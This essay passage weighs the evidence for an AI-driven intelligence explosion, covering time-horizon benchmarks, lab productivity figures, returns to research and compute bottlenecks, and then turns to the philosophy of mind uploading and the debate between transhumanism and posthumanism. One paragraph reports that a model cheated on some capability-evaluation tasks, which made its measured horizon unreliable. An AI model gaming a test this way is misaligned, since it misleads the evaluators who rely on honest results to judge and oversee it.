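
An intelligence explosion would also show up late in national statistics. Suppose an automated sector makes up 0.1 per cent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. At first it adds a tenth of a percentage point to growth, which is less than the usual error in the figures. Seven years later it makes up about 9 per cent of the economy and adds 9 percentage points a year. Nordhaus's tests would have shown almost no sign of it for most of that time.

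Even clear acceleration would not show that growth would reach infinity at some date. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI capability that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would still be finite on every date. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its entire future path, so measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out a mathematical singularity.

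The historical record shows that steady growth is not a law of nature. The economy's growth rate has already risen tenfold at least once, so anyone who calls another tenfold rise absurd has to account for that precedent. But the record cannot be used to predict the date of a singularity, because the process that drove the earlier acceleration no longer works as it did. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that falling birth rates explain how 10,000 years of acceleration could give way to about 150 years of steady growth in the richest economies.

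AI could restart the process if companies could use their profits to build machines that do research. More output would then produce more inventors again, even if the population did not grow. Kremer's million years of data contain no example of this, so we can only find out whether it is happening by looking at AI research.

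## Is AI research now speeding itself up?

AI now speeds up much of the work in AI research, but no published measurement shows an acceleration that would continue by itself. The evidence is easy to misread because it covers three things that can each change without the others: what AI systems can do, how fast AI research goes, and how much the economy has changed.

Fast progress alone is not evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as acceleration that AI systems could maintain even if human labour and computing power stopped growing. The leading companies have never operated without such growth. Their staff and computing power have both been growing roughly threefold a year, which would produce rapid improvement even if AI were not speeding up its own development.

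### What AI systems can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a system's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites METR's latest series, in which the horizon of the leading systems doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks.

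Anthropic's three examples don't show acceleration, since the horizon doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. METR's longer series did speed up, but *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, suggests that this happened because companies were rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and not because of self-improvement. The post predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing power and can no longer grow so fast.

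METR's tests are also becoming too easy to settle the question. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. In June 2026, METR could not reliably measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR (2026) says it is working on measuring longer horizons.

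AI has faced harder tests in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, their combined running time was about 100 years. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

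The proof is good evidence that thousands of copies of an AI system can work usefully on one problem, which some critics of the intelligence explosion had doubted. It is weaker evidence about AI research. A computer can check a proof with little computation, so the agents can quickly discard their mistakes. But researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works, and 10,000 agents would have to share the available chips.

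### How much faster the research goes

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In March it asked 130 research staff to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

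METR's "Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity" (2025) shows how unreliable such estimates can be. METR gave 16 developers 246 real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then. In a follow-up, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the tasks they agreed to do were a poor sample and the results probably understated the benefit. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. That is well below the figure from Anthropic's staff, though Anthropic's researchers may also use AI more effectively than most people.

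Anthropic also tests research skills directly by asking each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week closing 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, and the agents closed 97 per cent using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

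Skill at choosing what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments at which its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. This shows that the models are improving, but it does not show that they have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

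Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accuses the big companies of joining a "hype train", according to Scientific American. Companies gain from such claims, but a stronger reason for caution is that none of these figures measures how fast new models improve. Engineers could write eight times as much code and wait just as long for the results of an experiment.

Google DeepMind did try to measure its overall progress. Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), staff handed 11.9 per cent of code changes entirely to AI agents in September, up from 7.5 per cent in April. People contributed to the rest, and they remained essential for choosing research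 directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

Google's internal index of its models' abilities, based on 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The rise was 30 per cent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company attributed the above-trend score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more investment and computing power. This is the best public evidence against a large speed-up at one company. It doesn't rule out a moderate one, because a few months of data are rarely enough to distinguish a 30 per cent rise from chance.

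Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to say the opposite. He told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the models' capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he gave no details of how it worked. He also said that much of the improvement came from bets made six or seven months earlier, and that there had been no sudden change.

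Both accounts could be true. Kavukcuoglu was speaking after the release of newer models, and AI can also contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up. AI may be supplying only the extra research effort that a company needs each year as ideas get harder to find.

OpenAI has published less. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, it said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The increase shows that OpenAI thinks AI labour is worth the computing it uses, but doesn't show how much research that labour produces. According to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), the company aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

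People inside the companies expect the change to come sooner than outside forecasters did a year earlier. iXBT reports that specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in October 2026 that full self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether effective computing power, which combines better software with more hardware, would grow three times as fast by 2029. AI experts gave this a median chance of 20 per cent, and people with strong forecasting records gave it 8 per cent.

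### What has reached the economy

In "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom. Most of this gain comes from spending on AI rather than from what AI produces. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

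These figures are strong evidence that an economic explosion has not yet begun, but we can learn little from them about AI research. New tools take time to spread, as *AI as Normal Technology* argues, and an explosion in a small sector would barely affect national statistics at first. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI quickly gets better at tasks a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while its other abilities improve slowly for lack of data. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster without much effect on hospitals or building sites.

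Prices have changed much more than output. The research group Epoch AI estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

Only part of the fall in prices comes from better software, since cheaper chips and competition between sellers also reduce prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that removes the effect of better hardware, in which the computing needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test falls about 3.2-fold a year. That is still very fast, but the difference between 3.2 and 13 is large enough to change the answer to whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

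Money can also create a feedback loop before AI has much effect on GDP. A company that builds a better model can earn or raise more money, buy more chips and train an even better one. AI companies' revenues have grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for most of the spending, so the loop depends on their expectations. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, will spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, and that some investors are worried about the return.

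### Estimates of the returns to research

An intelligence explosion in software requires returns to research, *r*, above 1. In their 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated *r* by comparing the growth of software efficiency in a given field with the growth of research input. If efficiency doubles every six months and research input doubles every year, *r* is 2. They estimated a range of 1 to 4.

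Ege Erdil and colleagues applied similar methods to computer chess in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied them to computer vision and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The table lists the estimates collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, including its own.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
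|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mostly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
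| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central estimates of *r* are above 1, which makes an explosion plausible, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. The measurements behind the estimates are also poor, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use and their employee counts include salespeople as well as researchers. In a summary of their paper, Davidson and Houlden guess that a software explosion, if it happens, has about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten.

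*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, objects that *r* alone is not enough. The usual models assume that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the assumption were true, some number of first-year computing students would do better research than Radford, which is hard to believe. Making AI cheaper to run increases the number of automated researchers but does not enable them to do harder tasks.

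Tadepalli therefore sets two conditions. AI must become efficient fast enough to supply more and more research labour, and it must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep them from becoming a bottleneck. The first condition is the familiar one, with an *r* of 1.07. Tadepalli estimates the second from METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in its tests. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do, so if people were still needed for 10 per cent of the work, one doubling would reduce that to 4 per cent. The corresponding return is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

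When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible limits, both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. That figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it shouldn't be read as the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

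Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model helps researchers. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, that gain must double research effort to double efficiency again, which means each point must increase research effort by roughly 15 per cent.

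They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If Anthropic's staff were right that AI had since made them four times as productive, the gain was about 9 per cent per point. If AI had only doubled their productivity, the gain was about 4 per cent per point. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

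That is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration so far, but the conclusion depends on *r*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in research effort, tenfold progress would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to between 7 and 8 per cent per point. The staff's own estimate would then reach it, but a twofold gain would still fall short. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the present value.

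### Whether experiments need more computing power

All these estimates could be too optimistic if automated researchers have to wait for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tests this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing, for example by designing better experiments, but if it is below 1, computing remains a bottleneck.

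Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from the same data, depending on how they counted computing power. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that the companies could easily substitute computing for employees, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. But models also grew, so testing an idea at full size took more computing. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-sized experiments instead, each one had become more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing. The estimated elasticity was then close to zero, which would rule out an explosion unless ideas were becoming easier to find.

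Neither result is secure, because both rest on 27 observations and some guesswork. For example, Whitfill and Wu assume that the companies always used one-third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio was constant, but the result could be badly wrong if it changed over time.

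The strongest reply to the pessimistic result is that researchers do not have to test every idea at full size. If an experiment a thousandth of the size reliably predicts the full-size outcome, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. Human researchers already rely on small experiments, so this approach would remove the bottleneck only if AI systems became steadily better at learning from them, and nobody has shown that they will.

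Xataka reports that in 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, made one key component of Gemini 23 per cent faster. Its discoveries cut the time needed to train a model by only 1 per cent, according to Whitfill and Wu. A company has to improve many components to speed up the whole process, and some have little room left for improvement. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI cannot improve become the bottleneck.

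Past progress in algorithms may also have depended on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best recent ideas therefore help mainly when companies train bigger models. If computing power stopped growing, automated researchers might keep finding such ideas without being able to benefit from them.

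The newest models have not resolved this dispute. Tadepalli's simulations leave out computing for experiments, so they cannot show whether a shortage of it would stop an intelligence explosion. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that self-improvement might end early if researchers cannot evaluate new systems well and fast enough, or if the resources needed for each round grow too quickly.

### What would show a runaway

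*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a chain reaction of improvements like the one Yudkowsky described, and finds that it can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast without a chain reaction, for instance when companies keep adding researchers and chips. In the model, companies that share discoveries could set off a runaway together even if none could do so alone, so a steady trend at Google would not rule one out.

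The most informative test would be to hold staff and computing power fixed, or adjust carefully for their growth, and see whether algorithms still improve faster and faster. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could also randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down.

| What to measure | Result that would point to a runaway | Result that would count against one |
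|---|---|---|
| Time for algorithms to double in efficiency, with fixed staff and computing power | Each doubling takes less time than the last | Each doubling takes longer |
| Gain in research productivity for each point on the capabilities index | Stays above about 15 per cent if *r* is 1 | Stays well below that as models improve |
| Progress of teams that get far more AI labour but no more computing power | Speeds up substantially | Hardly changes |
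| Share of research work that only people can do | Keeps shrinking quickly | Stops shrinking |

The first row is the most direct test, but even a positive result would have to last for several doublings to rule out a temporary speedup. More code, longer time horizons and famous proofs would not be enough to show that AI research is speeding itself up, because all three could continue while the growth rate of AI progress stayed the same.

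A shortage of computing power might help show whether AI research is speeding itself up, since no company is likely to stop buying chips just to find out. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and electricity or investors' money could also run short. If models kept improving faster each year after computing power stopped growing, that would be much better evidence of a runaway than anything published so far. If progress slowed along with the supply of chips, it would suggest that most of the earlier progress had come from added computing power.

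## Could a person survive transfer to a machine?

Runaway progress in AI research might produce the technology to copy a human brain into a computer, but it would not determine whether anyone should use it. Kurzweil's merger of humans with machines and the transhumanist hope of outliving the body both require a person to survive such changes. People often confuse three questions: whether the resulting mind would be conscious, whether it would be the same person, and whether being the same person is what we should care about.

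### Patternism

Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of information, so anything that continues the pattern is that person, a view he calls patternism. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he points out that even long-lived neurons replace all their molecules within a month, and compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. In *Future Minds*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2008) describes patternism as an updated version of John Locke's theory that memory and self-reflection make someone the same person over time. In this version, the mind is a program that could run on silicon as well as on cells.

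The stream shows that a thing can last without keeping the same matter, but not that keeping the pattern is enough. If engineers built an identical stretch of stream in the next valley, there would be two streams, and nobody would say that the first one had moved.

### Would the upload be conscious?

Some philosophers think consciousness is essentially biological, so no upload could have it. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) sides with the functionalists. He admits that nobody knows how a computer could be conscious, but says the same is true of brains.

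Chalmers imagines tiny robots that replace your neurons one at a time, each sending exactly the signals its neuron would have sent. You behave as before and still say that you are conscious. Your consciousness might vanish when one particular neuron is replaced, but it seems unlikely that a single neuron could make that much difference. It might fade, so that halfway through you see in black and white while insisting that the colours are as bright as ever. Or it might stay throughout. Chalmers finds the last possibility by far the most plausible, and if he is right, the wholly artificial brain at the end is conscious too.

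Carrying out the procedure would not confirm this, because the robots guarantee that the patient will report normal experience whether or not the patient has it. The argument also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything about a neuron that matters. As Chalmers himself says, a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, and consciousness might be more like wetness than like calculation. In Nautilus' *Would You Have Any Cosmetic Neurology Done?*, Schneider said of uploading, "You wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you."

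### Would it be the same person?

A conscious upload could still be a different person from the original. An exact physical duplicate of you would be as conscious as you are, but anyone who shot you and spared the duplicate would still have killed you.

Suppose that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that Dave dies in any particular month, and if he survives each month, he survives them all. Chalmers finds this persuasive, and the case suggests that a change of material need not kill anyone. But similar reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap when only one grain is left, so perhaps survival comes in degrees and Dave survives a little less each month. Chalmers replies that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might then be killing us too.

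Now suppose a scanner copies Dave's brain without harming it. Chalmers calls the man who walks out of the clinic BioDave and the mind in the computer DigiDave. Both remember Dave's childhood, and both expect to go home to Dave's family. They can't both be Dave, because then they would be the same person, and one may be in pain while the other is not. Most people would say BioDave is Dave. If so, DigiDave has Dave's pattern without being Dave, and simple patternism is false. Schneider notes that Kurzweil discusses such puzzles without resolving them.

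The philosopher Derek Parfit made a third case famous. A teletransporter scans a traveller, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on another planet out of new matter. Because the replica is flesh and blood, hardly anyone doubts that it is conscious, so the case isolates the question of identity. Schneider argues that the traveller dies. If the machine had failed to destroy the original body, the traveller would still be on Earth and the replica would be someone else, and destroying that body can't change who the replica is.

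Some philosophers hold the "closest continuer" theory, on which you are whoever continues you most closely, so a replica is you only if the original has gone. That is consistent but odd, since a technician who spared the original by mistake would stop the replica from being you. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent thought teletransportation was survival and 31 per cent thought it was death. In a 2020 follow-up survey, just over half thought uploading was death and just over a quarter thought it was survival.

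Schneider also argues backwards from the end of the gradual case. After 100 months Dave's brain consists entirely of new matter, like the replica, so it can't be his, but no single percentage could mark the point where he died. She concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism. But Dave's brain keeps working throughout the gradual procedure, while the traveller's brain stops and another starts. Similarly, a ship remains the same ship when its crew replace the planks one by one, even though a duplicate built in another yard would be a different ship. Someone can therefore accept gradual replacement but refuse the scanner. Chalmers leans towards thinking that he would survive either, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan and considers gradual uploading the safest form of uploading.

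Patternists could account for this difference by requiring continuity in space and time as well as the same pattern. *Artificial You*, The Philosophers' Magazine's review of Schneider's later book, reports that she finds this "modified patternism" more realistic but still sees no principled place to draw the line. One difficulty is speed, because if Dave survives a replacement that takes months, he presumably survives one that takes hours, and then it is hard to say why one that takes seconds would kill him.

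### Does being the same person matter?

Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not the identity people worry about. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of your brain into two bodies, and two people wake up with your memories and character. They can't both be you, but this is hardly as bad as dying. On Parfit's view, a destructive upload might give you everything worth having in survival without strictly being you.

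In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, the philosopher Mark Walker reaches a similar position by separating types from tokens. If a fire destroys one copy of a novel, that token is gone, but the type survives in the other copies. Walker grants that uploading loses the token but argues that saving the type may be worth that loss.

Whether uploading is worth it depends on why you want to live. Even if the upload is another person, it could give much of what they want to a scientist who wants a theory finished or a father who wants someone to love and raise his daughter. Someone who wants to be alive next spring would get nothing from it in that case. The transhumanists' own FAQ lists backup copies among the advantages of uploading, but they have the same limitation.

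### Schneider's warning about enhancement

The problem also arises for people who keep their brains and add to them. Schneider asks whether you would survive deleting some bad chess habits, forgetting a whole relationship or gaining a new sense such as echolocation. If the changes destroy something essential to you, the smarter person who results will not be you, and she says that pursuing superintelligence could be an "alluring path to suicide".

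She borrows a puzzle that Thomas Reid posed in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he remembers the flogging, and as an old general he remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. If memory is what makes someone the same person over time, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is a contradiction. Philosophers usually avoid it by counting a chain of overlapping memories as enough, but a long enough chain could lead from you to a being with which you have nothing in common.

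In November 2026 Fortune printed Schneider's warning that people who enhance themselves may unknowingly end their lives. She has shown that patternists can't say which enhancements are safe, but not that enhancement kills people. Her objection is weaker against slow changes, which Bostrom compared to growing up. Kurzweil's view that exceeding our limits is what makes us human might show that the result would be human, but it doesn't answer her because it doesn't show that the result would be the same person.

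### Whether a mind needs its body

Posthumanists object that these thought experiments treat the body as a mere container for the mind, a habit Hayles traced to the mathematical definition of information. She and Braidotti both hold that a mind depends on a living body and its surroundings. Transhumanists reply that an upload could have a body. Their FAQ suggests a simulated one with all the usual sensations, or a rented robot for visiting the physical world.

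This is a good answer to the claim that a mind needs some body, but a weaker one to the claim that a human mind needs human hormones, hunger and fatigue, because engineers would then have to simulate much of the body's chemistry as well as its limbs. Nobody knows how much of that chemistry matters. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) include hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells among the things an emulation may need, and say that only experiments can show whether it does.

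Paralysis is some evidence that a person can do without much of the body's activity. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, has been unable to move below the neck since an accident in 2016, and he is still the same man. But his heart and glands still supply his brain, so his case is little evidence that a person could do without a living body altogether. No substitute, however good, would satisfy believers who regard the body they were born with as a gift.

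### Brain maps and emulations in 2026

The largest brain map so far, by number of neurons, is of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that it contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many. The record in 2020 was 25,000 neurons, and it has since doubled a little less often than every two years. To reach a whole human brain by the early 2040s, when Kurzweil expects uploading, the record would have to double about every ten months.

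Brain mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map and $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost heading towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. Most of the money goes to people who correct the computer's tracing. For a mouse, with 70 million neurons, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $7–21 billion for this work and $200–300 million for the images. Better AI could therefore greatly reduce the cost.

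An emulation also needs more than a wiring map. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that such a map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. Recording a living brain could supply some of this, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded every spike from even 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. Computers can already run simulations that approach the human brain in size, but these use simplified neurons and don't reproduce any real person's wiring.

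In March 2026 the head of the start-up Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company had connected an existing model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked towards food, cleaned itself and ate. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The model largely lacks learning and internal states such as hunger, the engineers chose by hand how its neurons affect the body, and separate software trained to imitate real flies moves the legs. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a few rules, such as "if dust, groom", could replace the brain model and produce much the same video. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon nevertheless plans within two years to emulate a mouse brain, which has 500 times as many neurons.

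### Implants and Kurzweil's nanobots

Implants have made more practical progress. In January 2024 a robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, which controls movement, and he can now move a cursor by thinking, as the journalist Ashlee Vance describes in *The Merge*. Two years later, Neuralink had 21 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Several can control a cursor about as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse, at 8 to 10 bits per second. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and one has fed himself with a robotic arm.

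No regulator has approved Neuralink's device for general use. In March 2026, China approved a different implant, NEO, for people with spinal cord injuries. Its sensors rest on the brain's protective membrane instead of piercing the cortex, according to Space Daily's *China approved the world's first commercial brain implant before Neuralink* (2026). China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that by July a paralysed patient in Shanghai had become the first person to receive a commercially approved brain implant.

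These devices restore abilities that most people already have, and they mainly carry signals out of the brain. Kurzweil's merger also requires sending many signals into the brain, through billions of nanobots that he expects in the 2030s. Neuralink has designed an implant to send images into the brains of blind people but has not yet implanted it in a person, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Musk forecast in 2024 that Neuralink would have a thousand patients by 2026, according to the same article. Unless AI speeds up the engineering enormously, Kurzweil's date for the nanobots is much too early.

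### What an experiment could settle

| Question | Could an experiment settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does a map of a dead brain contain its memories? | Yes, if researchers can read a particular memory from one |
| How much biology, and how much body, does an emulation need? | Yes, by leaving details out and comparing the result with the living animal |
| Would an upload think and act like the original person? | Largely, by testing it in situations that no record of the person covers |
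| Would it be conscious? | Not without an accepted theory of consciousness, since it would claim to be conscious either way |
| Would it be the same person? | No, since both answers predict the same observations |
| Does being the same person matter? | No, because this is a question about what to value |

Researchers have started on the first question. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, describes a $100,000 prize, which nobody has won, for the first true demonstration of reading a non-trivial memory from a static brain map.

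Human uploads would need careful testing, because a good imitation could pass an easy test. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would either recall it or report that it was missing.

No such test could show whether Dave had survived, because BioDave and DigiDave would both pass it and both say they were Dave. Chalmers expects most people to accept gradual uploading as survival once their friends have gone through it and seem unchanged. He may be right, but their friends would seem unchanged even if the procedure had killed them.

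People who pay to have their brains frozen can't wait for an answer, but Chalmers points out that they can leave instructions about what should happen to their brains. A convinced patternist can ask for a scan as soon as the technology works, while someone who doubts patternism would do better to ask for the brain itself to be revived.

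## Where the line between transhumanism and posthumanism runs

Transhumanists and posthumanists have often explained how they differ, but their explanations don't agree, partly because the people who draw the line can gain from where they put it. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied a similar problem in science in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). Philosophers had tried for decades to find a feature that separates science from everything else, such as Karl Popper's rule that evidence must be able to refute a scientific theory, and none had worked well. Gieryn asked instead how scientists persuade the public that there is a line. When scientists argue by crediting science with selected features that make it look better than a rival, he called it boundary work.

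Gieryn's main example is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who competed with the clergy and engineers for authority and public support. Tyndall described science as factual and useful when arguing against the clergy, but as pure theory when arguing against engineers, who had built steam engines and telegraphs with little help from scientists. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of bad faith for choosing the description that suited the occasion, because both are true.

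According to Gieryn, people are likely to do boundary work when they want to expand into a rival's territory, keep authority for themselves by treating others as impostors, or protect their independence by blaming outsiders for bad results. He expected to find it between schools of thought as well as between professions. All three motives fit the dispute over the posthuman.

### Four accounts of the difference

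Ferrando describes transhumanism and posthumanism as independent movements that arose at about the same time and that people confuse because both hold that the human can change. They divide over humanism, which transhumanists extend and posthumanists reject. Ferrando also warns that transhumanists risk "techno-reductionism", or treating the future of humanity as a question of technology alone. Because much of the world's population is still struggling to survive, such a movement could end up speaking for one class. The two sides can also approach the same project differently. For instance, posthumanists can discuss migration into space, but because they draw on critics of empire, they cannot support space "colonization", a common idea among transhumanists.

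Ranisch and Sorgner (2015), in *Post- and Transhumanism*, draw the line in nearly the same place but give more weight to what the two movements share. Both movements consider the "human" of humanism outdated and want to set people free. Transhumanists think human biology is outdated and want to free people from its limits, while posthumanists think the concept of the human is outdated and want to free people from the harm done by a false idea of humanity.

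These two accounts disagree about how central technology is to posthumanism. Ranisch and Sorgner define posthumanism by its focus on emerging technologies, because feminist and postcolonial writers had already attacked many of the same humanist ideas. Ferrando says that technology is not its main focus and that making it so would be another kind of reductionism.

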